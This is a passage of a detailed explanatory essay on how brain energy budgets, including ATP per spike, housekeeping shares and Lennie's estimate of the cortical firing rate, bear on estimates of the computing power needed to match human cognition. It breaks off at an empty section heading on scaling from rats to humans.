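# Brain energy use as a guide to the computing power needed for human-level cognition

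## What the brain spends its energy on and what a compute estimate counts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Physiologists have been measuring that power since the mid-twentieth century, and they estimate that half or more of it goes to electrical signalling between nerve cells. Because every signal uses energy, the energy supply limits how many signals the brain can send. Researchers have used this limit to estimate how fast a computer would have to calculate to do the brain's cognitive work, and forecasters have used the estimates to guess when artificial intelligence might match human abilities. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than thirty experts and surveyed the evidence in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The report makes several distinctions needed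 to answer the question in its title.

### Neurons, spikes and the sodium-potassium pump

The brain contains around 86 billion neurons, which are cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and about as many other cells. Most of the others are glia, which neuroscientists have traditionally regarded as support cells, although some of them also signal. A typical neuron has a cell body, a tree of dendrites that receive signals, and an axon, a long thin extension that carries signals away and branches at its end. The branches connect to other neurons, usually at their dendrites, through synapses, junctions where a narrow gap separates the two cells. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020), which summarises a longer study, puts the number of synapses at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, or thousands per neuron.

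The signalling depends on an imbalance of ions, which are atoms that carry an electric charge. A neuron has much less sodium and much more potassium inside than outside, and this imbalance keeps a voltage across the cell's membrane. The voltage is called the resting potential when the cell is not signalling. If incoming signals push the voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open and sodium rushes in; potassium then flows out more slowly and the voltage falls back. This brief pulse is called a spike, or action potential. It travels down the axon to the synapses, where it lets in calcium, which sometimes triggers the release of a chemical called a neurotransmitter. The neurotransmitter crosses the gap and opens channels in the receiving neuron, and the ions that flow through them make that neuron more or less likely to fire. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is called a synaptic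 event.

These flows need no fuel as they happen, because the ions move down a gradient that already exists. The cell uses energy afterwards to move every sodium ion that entered back out against the gradient. Otherwise, it would soon be unable to fire. A protein in the membrane, the sodium-potassium pump, expels three sodium ions for each molecule of ATP (adenosine triphosphate) it breaks down. ATP carries usable energy in cells.

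This fixed ratio lets physiologists convert ion flows into energy use. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, used it to work out an energy budget, an itemised estimate of how much ATP each process in brain tissue uses. They counted one ATP for each calcium ion removed. They ignored chloride, which carries inhibitory signals, because restoring its gradient takes less than 1 per cent of the energy needed for an equal change in sodium. Sodium accounts for most of the total because it enters at almost every stage: during the spike, through the receptors of the next neuron, and by slow leakage when the cell is silent. The pump removes sodium the same way wherever it came from, so a measurement of the pump's total consumption combines the energy used to send signals with the energy used to stay ready to send them.

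Cells also need ATP for housekeeping, which includes making lipids and proteins, rebuilding their internal skeleton and moving materials along their axons.

### The whole-brain figures

An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kg, or 2 per cent of a 70 kg body. The review *Synapses* bases the familiar figure of 20 per cent on oxygen use: at rest, the brain consumes about 49 of the 250 millilitres that the body takes up each minute. *Where Is the Oxygen?* quotes the physiologist Seymour Kety, who put the brain's consumption at close to 3.5 millilitres per 100 grams per minute. Researchers in the 1950s got such numbers by measuring blood flow with nitrous oxide and multiplying it by the difference in oxygen between blood entering and leaving the brain.

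*The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts the brain's energy use at about 400 kilocalories a day, or roughly 20 W. Burning glucose releases about 21 joules per millilitre of oxygen, so the brain's oxygen consumption of 49 millilitres a minute corresponds to a slightly lower 17 W. Some estimates are lower still. Zimmer (2006) reported in *You're a Dim Bulb* that the Stanford bioengineer Kwabena Boahen used a figure of 10 W. The difference hardly matters here, since compute estimates for the brain differ by many factors of ten.

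The brain's 20 W is the rate at which it uses energy from fuel. According to *Brain Temperature*, only about 40 per cent of the energy in glucose goes into making ATP and the rest turns directly into heat, which leaves about 8 W for the ion pumps and everything else that runs on ATP. An estimate of how many spikes the brain can sustain should therefore start from the 8 W, but a comparison with a computer's electricity use should use the full 20 W.

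The brain stores very little ATP, so production has to keep pace with use. Zhu and Chen (2018) calculate in *In vivo X-Nuclear MRS Imaging Methods for Quantitative Assessment of Neuroenergetic Biomarkers* that the whole brain holds about 2 grams of ATP at any moment but makes 7 to 8 kilograms a day. At that rate, the entire stock turns over in less than half a minute.

The brain's 20 W power consumption changes little with what a person is doing. Effortful tasks raise it by only about 5 per cent over rest, according to a research review described in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025). *The restless brain* gives a similar figure, "often less than 5%".

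### How physiologists measure brain energy

Measuring ATP directly in a living human brain is highly invasive, so most studies measure something related to it. In positron emission tomography (PET), the subject receives a radioactively labelled form of glucose, and the scanner shows where cells take it up. PET does not show what happens to the glucose afterwards, which can greatly affect how much ATP it produces. A molecule that cells burn completely yields more than 30 ATP, while one that ends up as lactate yields two. For the brain as a whole, the error is probably modest. Complete burning uses six molecules of oxygen per molecule of glucose, and Kety found a ratio of 5.54, so if unburned glucose explains the whole shortfall, about 92 per cent of the glucose burns completely. In a tumour or after a stroke, the usual relation between glucose uptake and ATP production may not hold.

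Magnetic resonance spectroscopy measures ATP more directly. ATP contains phosphorus, and in a strong magnetic field phosphorus nuclei give off a signal from which researchers can work out how fast the brain makes the molecule. The signal is faint because the compounds are so dilute, so the method needs very powerful magnets and averaging over many measurements. Zhu, Qiao and colleagues (2012) used it in *Quantitative imaging of energy expenditure in human brain* and found that grey matter, where the cell bodies and most synapses lie, turns over ATP three times as fast as white matter, which consists mainly of axons. They estimated that a single cortical neuron in a resting person uses about 4.7 billion ATP molecules per second.

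Using spectroscopy, Zhu and Chen report that the whole human brain uses 8 to 9 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. Kety's figure for oxygen use, obtained with a quite different technique, agrees with this. It is 1.6 micromoles of oxygen per gram per minute, which makes about 8 micromoles of ATP at five or more ATP per oxygen molecule. Animal figures are a good deal higher. *Brain energy usage*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological quantities, lists 21 micromoles for the whole mammalian brain and 33 to 50 for the neocortex. Howarth and colleagues attribute the 33 to 50 to rat grey matter. An energy budget for rat tissue therefore needs rescaling before anyone applies it to people.

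PET and spectroscopy show how much energy the brain uses but not what it uses the energy for. To find that out, experimenters block one process and measure how far oxygen consumption falls. The poison ouabain, for example, blocks the sodium-potassium pump. *Oxygen and glucose consumption related to Na+-K+ transport in canine brain* (1981) describes an experiment on living dogs in which researchers first stopped the brain's electrical activity with a barbiturate, then gave lidocaine to reduce the leakage of ions, and then gave ouabain. Lidocaine and ouabain together removed about 40 per cent of the metabolism that was left after the barbiturate. The experiment could not identify the processes that used the other 60 per cent.

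In *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016) measured how much energy goes to processes other than signalling. They applied blockers one at a time to thin slices of hippocampus from ten-day-old rats and tracked oxygen use with a sensor in the tissue. Ouabain, which blocks the sodium-potassium pump, halved oxygen use, but only when the surrounding fluid contained no calcium. With calcium present, oxygen use did not fall significantly, presumably because stopping the pump lets calcium build up inside the cells, which then use energy to remove it. Turnover of the cell skeleton accounted for 47 per cent of oxygen use, and lipid and protein synthesis for another 18 per cent.

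These shares add up to 115 per cent, so they are approximate. The neurons in the slices also fired very little, since drugs that stopped all spikes did not measurably change oxygen use. The half of the energy that went to the pump therefore mostly maintained resting potentials. Signalling takes more energy in a working brain, so housekeeping would take a smaller share there than in the slices. From earlier work with pump blockers in living animals, Engl and colleagues put this non-signalling share at around 45 per cent. Howarth and colleagues cite 25 per cent for rodent cortical grey matter and 50 per cent for the whole brain. These figures leave between half and three quarters of the ATP for signalling, including resting potentials. That uncertainty carries over into any estimate of how many spikes the brain's energy supply can support.

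### What a FLOP measures

Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in something like scientific notation, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. In 2020, a V100, a graphics chip then common in AI work, could perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost around $10,000, while the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku reached 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and cost about $1 billion.

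Running compute is the FLOP/s a system needs to operate. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce it. The two can differ greatly. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. The brain's power consumption bears most directly on running compute, since it is the rate at which an existing brain uses energy. To estimate training compute from it, a forecaster needs further assumptions, especially about how much experience the system must have before it performs well.

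FLOP/s also leaves out other things a computer needs, such as memory and the ability to move data quickly. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the synapses, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumes that everything other than FLOP/s is in adequate supply, so the resulting estimates do not show that any particular machine could perform the brain's tasks. The estimates assume that some number of FLOP/s would be enough for those tasks, but not that the brain itself performs anything resembling a FLOP. A task here is a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a software problem and producing working code within an hour. The estimates do not cover whether the machine would be conscious.

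### Sufficient, minimum and "equivalent"

The question of how much computing power the brain has can mean several things, which Carlsmith separates with a comparison. Someone wants to build a brick bridge across a river and wonders whether the bricks at hand are enough. The only existing bridge is made of steel. By working out how many bricks would do what that much steel does, the builder might conclude that 100,000 are enough. The brain can support a similar estimate of how many FLOP/s would be enough, with the right software, for any cognitive task a human brain performs.

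The minimum number of bricks needed for the bridge might be far below 100,000, and studying the old bridge will not show how far. Similarly, there may be much more efficient ways of doing the brain's work, because evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch and had to work within limits on volume, energy and genome size. Paul Christiano, one of Carlsmith's advisers, expected the brain's computation to be close to the minimum for at least some tasks, those on which its methods are nearly as efficient as possible and take up most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate this suggestion. If it is right, we can learn more about the minimum from the brain than the bridge comparison implies.

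The number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain, a phrase common in popular accounts, is undefined until someone specifies what the computer must match. If it only has to perform the same tasks, the question is again how many FLOP/s are sufficient, or what the minimum is. If it must also work in the way the brain does, the number depends on how closely. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail, from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that includes the random behaviour of single molecules. A definition could also require that engineers be able to find the system through a realistic training process, but this raises questions that brain physiology cannot settle.

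Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough. This is an estimate of what would suffice, not of the brain's computing power or the minimum a machine would need.

There are three ways to use energy figures in such an estimate. The first is to divide the ATP available for spikes by the ATP each spike uses, which gives an average firing rate, and then multiply that rate by the number of synapses and by the FLOP needed to imitate each synaptic event. The second is to calculate a physical upper limit from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. The third is to compare the brain's wattage with a machine's directly. In the remark that Zimmer reported, Boahen compared a brain that handles 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second on 10 W with a computer of the same processing power, which would need a gigawatt.

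## How the energy budget of cortical signalling is worked out

To work out how many spikes the brain's ATP supply can support, a forecaster needs to know how much ATP one spike uses. Most estimates go back to Attwell and Laughlin's *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001), which built a bottom-up budget mostly from rat and mouse data. They counted the sodium ions that enter a neuron during each kind of signal and divided by three to get the ATP needed to pump them out. They then multiplied by how often each signal occurs and by the number of neurons in a gram of cortex to get a total they could compare with the cortex's actual energy use.

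### The cost of one spike

A cell membrane stores charge like a capacitor, so changing its voltage by a given amount takes a fixed charge per unit of area. During a spike, sodium ions carry this charge into the cell. The minimum number of sodium ions needed for a spike therefore depends on the membrane's area, its capacitance (about 1 microfarad per square centimetre) and the size of the voltage change.

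Most of the membrane area is in the axon. In rodent cortex, a spike travels along about 4 cm of axon within the grey matter, counting all the branches. The axon is 0.3 micrometres thick, and raising its voltage by 100 millivolts takes 236 million sodium ions. The cell body needs another 12 million, and the dendrites, whose voltage changes by about half as much, need 39 million. The minimum for the whole neuron is about 288 million.

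A real spike lets in more sodium than this because potassium channels open before the sodium channels have all closed. Potassium flowing out cancels part of the charge flowing in, so extra sodium has to enter. In 1975 the physiologist Alan Hodgkin estimated from the squid giant axon that this overlap quadruples sodium entry. Attwell and Laughlin used Hodgkin's factor, which gave 1.15 billion sodium ions and 384 million ATP per spike. Computer models of two rodent neurons gave similar figures of 330 million and 540 million ATP.

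### Synapses and resting potentials

A spike also makes the synapses at the end of the axon release neurotransmitter, in packets called vesicles. At most cortical synapses the neurotransmitter is glutamate, which excites the next neuron, and each vesicle holds about 4,000 molecules of it. Removing the ions that then enter the next neuron through its receptors takes about 137,000 ATP. Chemical signalling inside that neuron adds 3,000. In the sending terminal, removing the calcium that triggered the release takes 12,000, and recovering and repackaging the glutamate takes 11,000. The total is about 164,000 ATP per vesicle. The receiving side uses most of it because about 100 ions enter the next neuron for every molecule of glutamate released.

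The axon of an average rodent cortical neuron has about 8,000 terminals. Attwell and Laughlin assumed that a spike has a one in four chance of releasing a vesicle at each terminal, so each spike releases 2,000 vesicles on average, which uses 328 million ATP molecules. The spike itself uses another 384 million, bringing the total to about 710 million.

Neurons also use ATP when they are silent, because sodium leaks in and potassium leaks out all the time. The pump takes in two potassium ions for every three sodium ions it expels, so each ATP moves one net positive charge out of the cell. In a resting cell the sodium leak must be three times the pump's net current and the potassium leak twice that current. These two conditions give

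I = (V_Na − V)(V − V_K) / [R(V + 2V_Na − 3V_K)]

where I is the pump's net current, V the resting potential and R the electrical resistance of the cell. V_Na and V_K are the voltages at which sodium and potassium would stop flowing. For a neuron with a resting potential of −70 millivolts and a resistance of 200 megaohms, with V_Na at +50 and V_K at −100 millivolts, the current is about 55 picoamperes, or roughly 340 million ATP per second. A glial cell uses about 100 million. The budget assumes one glial cell per neuron, which is roughly right for the cortex.

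The last step requires a firing rate. Average rates in freely moving rats ranged from 1.5 to 4 Hz, depending on the study and the brain area. Attwell and Laughlin chose 4 Hz, reasoning that animals get little stimulation in laboratories. At that rate, a neuron and its glial cell use 3.29 billion ATP molecules per second. A gram of rodent cortex contains about 92 million neurons, so signalling should use 30 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute.

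### Correcting the factor of four

Hodgkin's factor was far too high for mammals. The Scientist's *Neurons don't waste energy* describes how Henrik Alle and colleagues tested it in 2009 on axons from the rat hippocampus. They recorded the voltage of a spike as it travelled down the axon, then applied the same voltage to a small patch of membrane and measured the sodium and potassium currents separately. The two currents hardly overlapped, so the axons wasted little energy on currents that cancel each other.

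Carter and Bean (2009), in *Sodium entry during action potentials of mammalian central neurons*, made similar measurements in mouse neurons at body temperature. In pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, only about 25 per cent more sodium entered than the minimum. Howarth and colleagues put their figure, 1.24, into the 2001 calculation in place of 4. Multiplying the minimum of 288 million sodium ions by 1.24 gives 357 million, so a spike uses about 120 million ATP instead of 384 million.

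They changed nothing else in the cortical budget, so the other processes use as much ATP as before but account for a larger share of a smaller total. The shares below are as published, and the amounts are calculated from the figures above.

| Process | ATP per neuron per second, 2001 | Share, Attwell and Laughlin | ATP per neuron per second, 2012 | Share, Howarth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
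| Spikes | 1.54 billion | 47% | 0.48 billion | 21% |
| Receptors of the receiving neuron | 1.12 billion | 34% | 1.12 billion | 50% |
| Resting potentials, neurons and glia | 0.44 billion | 13% | 0.44 billion | 20% |
| Calcium entry and vesicle cycling | 0.10 billion | 3% | 0.10 billion | 5% |
| Transmitter recycling | 0.09 billion | 3% | 0.09 billion | 4% |
| All signalling | 3.29 billion | | 2.23 billion | |

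A spike and its synaptic events are now estimated to use about 450 million ATP molecules, nearly three quarters of them at the synapses. Anyone who divides an energy supply by the energy used per spike therefore has to decide whether to include the synaptic share. The BioNumbers entry *ATP molecules to be hydrolyzed to initiate the action potential* still gives the older figure of 384 million.

The figure of 120 million ATP per spike is an average for a simplified neuron, and individual cells can differ from it greatly. BioNumbers also lists an estimate by Hallermann and colleagues (2012), who fully reconstructed one large pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the rat cortex and modelled it on a computer. They estimated that it used 480 to 800 million ATP per spike, four to seven times the average, with about 90 per cent used to carry the spike into the dendrites and the axon. A cell of this type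 has far more membrane to charge than the average neuron, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Does the budget match measured energy use?

The 2001 budget seemed to match measurements well. It assigned 30 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute to signalling, out of the 33 to 50 that rat grey matter uses. Attwell and Laughlin added 10 for housekeeping. Blocking the pump or inducing a coma cuts the energy use of the brain as a whole to about half, or roughly 10 micromoles per gram per minute, and they assumed that housekeeping in grey matter uses the same amount. The total came to 40, near the middle of the measured range, with housekeeping at 25 per cent.

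A lower estimate of the energy used per spike reduced the signalling figure from 30 to 20.4 micromoles. Howarth and colleagues kept housekeeping at 25 per cent of the total and got a total of 27.2, which is below the whole measured range. But keeping the share fixed also cut housekeeping from 10 micromoles to 6.8, and a cell has no reason to use less energy making lipids because its spikes use less. If housekeeping stays at 10, the total is 30.4, still slightly too low. If housekeeping takes half of all the energy, the total is 40.7, which is within the measured range.

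Howarth and colleagues consider uncertainty about housekeeping the most likely reason for the mismatch. Housekeeping would have to account for between 38 and 59 per cent of the energy used in grey matter to close the gap on its own. Those values are possible, but no independent measurement supports them. As long as the housekeeping figure can be adjusted to cover any difference, agreement with the measured total is weak evidence that the estimated energy per spike is right.

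The missing energy could also be going to synapses. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* suggests that the early budgets gave spikes a larger share than synapses because they used too low a release probability. In cortical neurons near body temperature, the probability is 0.5 to 0.64 when they fire slowly, and it may fall by more than half above 5 Hz. Attwell and Laughlin's value of 0.25 allows for this fall, but the budget's firing rate of 4 Hz is intermediate, so the probability may be higher. Doubling it to 0.5 in the corrected budget raises signalling to about 32 micromoles and, with housekeeping still at 25 per cent, the total to about 43, which is well inside the measured range.

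The ion flow at each synapse is even less certain. Published values for how many receptor channels one vesicle opens on a cortical pyramidal neuron range from 15 to 200. Attwell and Laughlin mainly used more reliable data from other parts of the brain. This uncertainty mattered less when spikes were estimated to use the most energy. Receptors are now estimated to use half of the signalling energy, so an error in the ion flow changes the total more than an equal percentage error in the energy used per spike.

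The signalling estimate also depends on the assumed firing rate. At 1.5 Hz, the lower end of the rat data, the corrected budget gives only about 10 micromoles for signalling if the release probability stays the same. The rate also varies with the animal's activity. In the part of the rodent cortex that processes touch from the whiskers, neurons average 3.8 Hz during sleep and 7.8 Hz when the animal runs through a textured environment.

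### What housekeeping energy pays for

Attwell and Laughlin could identify only a small part of the 10 micromoles they allowed for housekeeping. Protein synthesis in the rat brain uses about 0.4 micromoles per gram per minute, and they thought lipid metabolism might use another 1 micromole. Nobody had determined how much energy it takes to move materials along axons.

In brain slices studied by Engl and colleagues, rebuilding the cell skeleton and making lipids and proteins accounted for about 65 per cent of oxygen use. But the slices used only 0.47 millimoles of oxygen per litre of tissue per minute, compared with about 6 in the grey matter of conscious adult rats, so these processes used about 0.3, or 5 per cent of the adult rate. If adult tissue uses the same amount for them, and housekeeping takes 25 per cent of its energy, they account for only about a fifth of housekeeping.

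They may well use less in adults. In rats this young, neurons are still growing and forming synapses quickly, and the cell's actin skeleton becomes more stable later. It also turns over faster when neurons are inactive, as they were in the slices. Much of what the budgets call housekeeping is therefore still just the energy left over after signalling is subtracted, and some of it may be signalling that the budgets have undercounted.

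### The cerebellum

Howarth and colleagues also updated a more detailed budget for the cortex of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. There, resting potentials take 54 per cent of signalling energy, receptors 22 per cent and spikes 17 per cent.

The difference comes from the granule cells. These tiny neurons outnumber the Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, by 274 to one. A Purkinje cell uses 62 times as much energy as a granule cell, but the granule cells together use 67 per cent of the signalling energy and the Purkinje cells only 15 per cent. A granule cell receives only about four excitatory inputs and has an axon about 4.5 millimetres long, so it uses 71 per cent of its signalling energy to maintain its resting potential.

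Energy use is therefore a much weaker guide to firing rates in the cerebellum than in the cerebral cortex. Doubling the granule cells' assumed rate from 3 to 6 Hz raises predicted signalling energy by only 17 per cent, and doubling the Purkinje cells' rate from 50 to 100 Hz raises it by 8 per cent. In the corrected budget for the cerebral cortex, doubling the firing rate would raise it by about 80 per cent.

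Applying the energy used per cortical spike to all 86 billion neurons in the human brain would badly misstate where the brain uses energy. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* (2026) reports that only about 16 billion of these neurons are in the cerebral cortex, and that most of the rest are granule cells in the cerebellum.

The predicted signalling energy in the cerebellum is 12.8 micromoles per gram per minute, and the measured total is 20.5. Howarth and colleagues again assign the difference to housekeeping, which would then account for 38 per cent of the total. The measured total did rule out one assumption, that the resting membrane of the granule cell's axon leaks as much per unit of area as that of its cell body. If it did, signalling alone would use 44.9 micromoles, more than twice what the tissue consumes.

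### Budgets for the human brain

Human cortex has three to ten times fewer neurons per gram than rodent cortex but about as many synapses, so each neuron has more of them. Attwell and Laughlin calculated that a tenfold difference would raise the share of signalling energy going to receptors from 34 to about 74 per cent and reduce energy use per gram by 54 per cent, to about 14 micromoles per minute. Measured energy use in monkey cortex is also 54 per cent lower than in rat cortex. The calculation got the direction right, but the exact match is partly luck, because it used the old estimate of the energy used by a spike and the most extreme neuron density.

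Human cortex can use less energy per gram than rat cortex and still use more per neuron. Zhu and colleagues estimated that human cortex uses 4.7 billion ATP molecules per neuron per second, while the corrected rat budget, with housekeeping at 25 per cent, comes to about 3 billion.

In 2003, Peter Lennie used the bottom-up method to estimate how fast human cortical neurons can fire on the energy available to them. Yu, Herman and colleagues built separate budgets for rats and humans in *Evaluating the gray and white matter energy budgets of human brain function* (2018), using each species' own anatomy and electrical recordings. They checked the results against glucose use measured with PET and other methods. In the cortex of an awake, resting person, signalling uses about 70 per cent of the energy from burning glucose and other processes use about 30 per cent. In white matter the proportions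 are nearly reversed. Inhibitory neurons and glia together use 15 to 20 per cent, and excitatory neurons use the rest.

Other studies have found similar shares for signalling. Scientific American reported a study, co-written by the radiologist Wei Chen, that attributed two thirds of the brain's energy use to signalling and one third to housekeeping. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* cites work on rats and humans in which signalling used about 80 per cent of the energy.

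The firing rate is much less settled. Yu and colleagues inferred from their budget and magnetic resonance data that excitatory neurons in the awake human cortex signal at about 1.2 Hz, roughly a quarter of the rate in rats. Attwell and Laughlin had thought that primate neurons might average 9 Hz. The energy a neuron uses per second depends heavily on this rate, so two human budgets can give the same share of energy to signalling and still imply very different numbers of spikes.

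### Proposed revisions in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still relies on the 2012 shares. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026), which simulates the effects of sleep on a network of spiking neurons, assigns 16 per cent of the energy to spikes, 44 per cent to synaptic transmission and about 40 per cent to housekeeping and resting potentials. These are Howarth and colleagues' cortical shares from the version of the budget that sets housekeeping at 25 per cent and falls short of measured energy use.

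*Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* (2025), a review, accepts the lower estimate of the energy used per spike but suggests that the budgets may have underestimated the energy used to recycle vesicles, because terminals become much worse at retrieving used vesicles when an experimenter suddenly stops ATP production. This shows that retrieval needs ATP, but not that it uses much. The 2001 budget includes about 800 ATP per vesicle for release and retrieval, out of a total of 164,000. Even ten times as much would add only about 4 per cent to that total.

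Menzikov, Zaichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors*, question the usual view that inhibition uses almost no energy. The standard argument is that chloride has little tendency to flow at the resting potential, but they argue that it flows more strongly when the neuron is also receiving excitatory input. They also hypothesise that some of the receptors break down ATP themselves. They cite a site on the receptor that can split ATP, chemicals that mimic part of the ATP molecule and can weaken the receptor's function, and the fact that inhibitory neurons fail first when oxygen or glucose runs short. The last point has the same weakness as the vesicle evidence, since a cell can be sensitive to a shortage without using much energy.

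Even if they are right, the cortical budget might barely change. Attwell and Laughlin treated every synapse as excitatory, although about 10 per cent are inhibitory, and Howarth and colleagues kept that simplification. The budget therefore already assumes that inhibitory synapses use as much energy as excitatory ones. Attwell and Laughlin calculated that their total would fall by only 3 per cent if reversing chloride flows at inhibitory synapses took no energy.

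## From energy supply to average firing rate

The rodent budgets start from a firing rate and predict the cortex's energy use. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, did the reverse for humans. From the cortex's energy use, he estimated an average firing rate of 0.16 Hz, or about one spike every six seconds. Attwell and Laughlin had assumed 4 Hz for rats, which is 25 times as high.

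### Lennie's calculation

Brain scans show that the resting human cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. Lennie assumed that each glucose molecule yields 30 ATP, which gives 12 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. Lennie also estimated that the cortex weighs 475 grams, so the whole cortex uses 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules per minute.

Blocking the sodium-potassium pump cuts energy use by about half, so Lennie assigned the pump half of the cortex's total, or 1.7 × 10²¹ ATP per minute. The pump uses most of that to maintain resting potentials. He multiplied the rat figures by the ratio of human to rat membrane areas and got 860 million ATP per second for a human neuron and 310 million for an astrocyte, a type of glial cell. By his count the cortex has 19 billion neurons and almost as many glia, so resting potentials take 1.3 × 10²¹ ATP per minute. That leaves 3.9 ×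 10²⁰ ATP per minute, about 12 per cent of the cortex's energy, for reversing the ion flows that spikes cause.

Reversing the flows from one spike takes 2.2 billion ATP. The average rate is then

3.9 × 10²⁰ / (60 × 2.2 × 10⁹ × 1.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.16 spikes per neuron per second

where the 60 converts minutes to seconds and the last number is the count of neurons.

The full energy cost of a spike is slightly higher, at 2.4 billion ATP, or 3.3 times the rat figure. Lennie's average human neuron has 100 mm of axon within the cortex, 10 mm of dendrite and 17,500 synapses, which release transmitter half the time. Receptors on the receiving neurons account for 52 per cent of the cost, the axon for 33 per cent, the dendrites for 6 per cent and the cell body for 0.25 per cent. The sodium-potassium pump uses all of this energy, which comes to 91 per cent of the total, or 2.2 billion ATP. Releasing the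 transmitter takes another 5 per cent and recycling it 4 per cent. Lennie was right to leave these two out, because he was dividing up the pump's energy.

AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015), a review by a group that studies the future of AI, treats the change from 2.4 to 2.2 billion as a small error. It divides by 2.4 billion and gets 2.7 billion spikes per second across the cortex. That is an average of 0.14 Hz for 19 billion neurons, although the review still gives Lennie's 0.16 Hz.

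Lennie also worked out how far the rate could rise by changing five inputs at once, all in the direction that allows more spikes: less reliable synapses, some insulated axons, thicker axons and dendrites, higher glucose use and a larger share for the pump. The rate rose to 0.94 Hz. He then calculated how much energy higher rates would require, regardless of the cortex's actual supply. At an average of 1.8 Hz, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 Hz more than the whole body.

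### A small remainder between two large numbers

The calculation is easier to examine for a single neuron. If E is the cortex's total energy use per neuron, f the pump's share of it, R the energy that resting potentials take (including the neuron's share of the glia) and c the pumping per spike, the firing rate is

r = (fE − R) / c

Lennie's figures give about 3.0 billion ATP per second for E and 1.16 billion for R. The pump can use 1.5 billion, but resting potentials take more than three quarters of that, leaving only 0.34 billion for spikes. A small error in either of the larger numbers therefore causes a large error in the remainder. The firing rate would rise by a third if resting potentials took 10 per cent less, and fall to zero if they took 30 per cent more.

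The error analysis in Lennie's supplement shows that a single source of uncertainty can change the rate substantially, although he wrote that none would. Estimates of the pump's share range from 40 to 60 per cent, which moves the rate between 0.02 and 0.30 Hz. The highest published figure for glucose use gives 0.51 Hz. He also called the estimate of energy use at rest "less firm" than the others. It is based on a higher electrical resistance in neurons than most experiments have found, and a lower resistance would mean more leakage and even fewer spikes.

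The first eight rows below are Lennie's results. The last three are not in his paper and come from putting other values into the formula.

| Assumption | Average rate (Hz) |
|---|---|
| Lennie's best estimate | 0.16 |
| Pump uses 40% of energy | 0.02 |
| Pump uses 60% of energy | 0.30 |
| Glucose use of 0.60 micromoles per gram per minute | 0.51 |
| Synapses fail 20% of the time | 0.12 |
| Synapses fail 80% of the time | 0.24 |
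| Half as many neurons in the same volume | 0.23 |
| All axons within the cortex insulated with myelin | 0.18 |
| Resting potentials take 10% less | 0.21 |
| Sodium entry 1.24 times the minimum, not 4 times | 0.22 |
| Pump uses 75% of energy | 0.50 |

The change to sodium entry, which Howarth and colleagues made to the rat budget, cuts the energy for carrying a spike through the cell from 920 million ATP to about 285 million. The receptors use more than that, so the total pumping per spike falls only from 2.2 to about 1.6 billion ATP. A second correction, for more reliable synapses, could cancel the resulting gain in firing rate. Lennie noted that synapses fail less than 20 per cent of the time when spikes are infrequent, and *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* also describes release in human cortex as highly probable. With both corrections,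 the rate returns to about 0.15 Hz.

The pump's share of the energy matters much more. Half is reasonable for the whole brain, but in the rodent budgets housekeeping uses only 25 per cent of grey matter's energy. If the pump uses the other 75 per cent, human neurons can fire at an average of 0.50 Hz.

*The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) itemises Yu and colleagues' energy budget for human grey matter. Housekeeping takes 11 per cent, resting potentials take 20 per cent, and spikes, synapses and transmitter recycling take the remaining 70 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in Lennie's budget. The energy per spike is roughly the same in both budgets. Jamadar and colleagues give 1.58 billion ATP per second for excitatory synaptic transmission at 1 Hz, and Lennie gives 1.2 billion for the receptors. If 70 per cent of Lennie's total went to spikes, at about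 1.8 billion ATP each after the sodium correction, the rate would be 1.2 Hz, which is the rate Yu and colleagues inferred for excitatory neurons. The exact match is partly luck, but it suggests that the gap between 0.16 and 1.2 Hz comes mostly from how the budgets divide the energy.

Assuming that all the energy goes to signalling gives a firmer upper limit, which does not depend on this division. AI Impacts points out that Lennie's estimate would then be too low by only a factor of eight, and concludes that cortical neurons are unlikely to spike much more than once per second. At 2.4 billion ATP per spike, the limit is about 1.3 Hz, or about 1.7 Hz with the sodium correction. The true average must be lower, because neurons that used all their energy for spikes could not maintain the resting potentials that spikes depend on. The limit still depends on Lennie's glucose figure and on synapses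 working as they do in rats.

### Scaling from rats to humans

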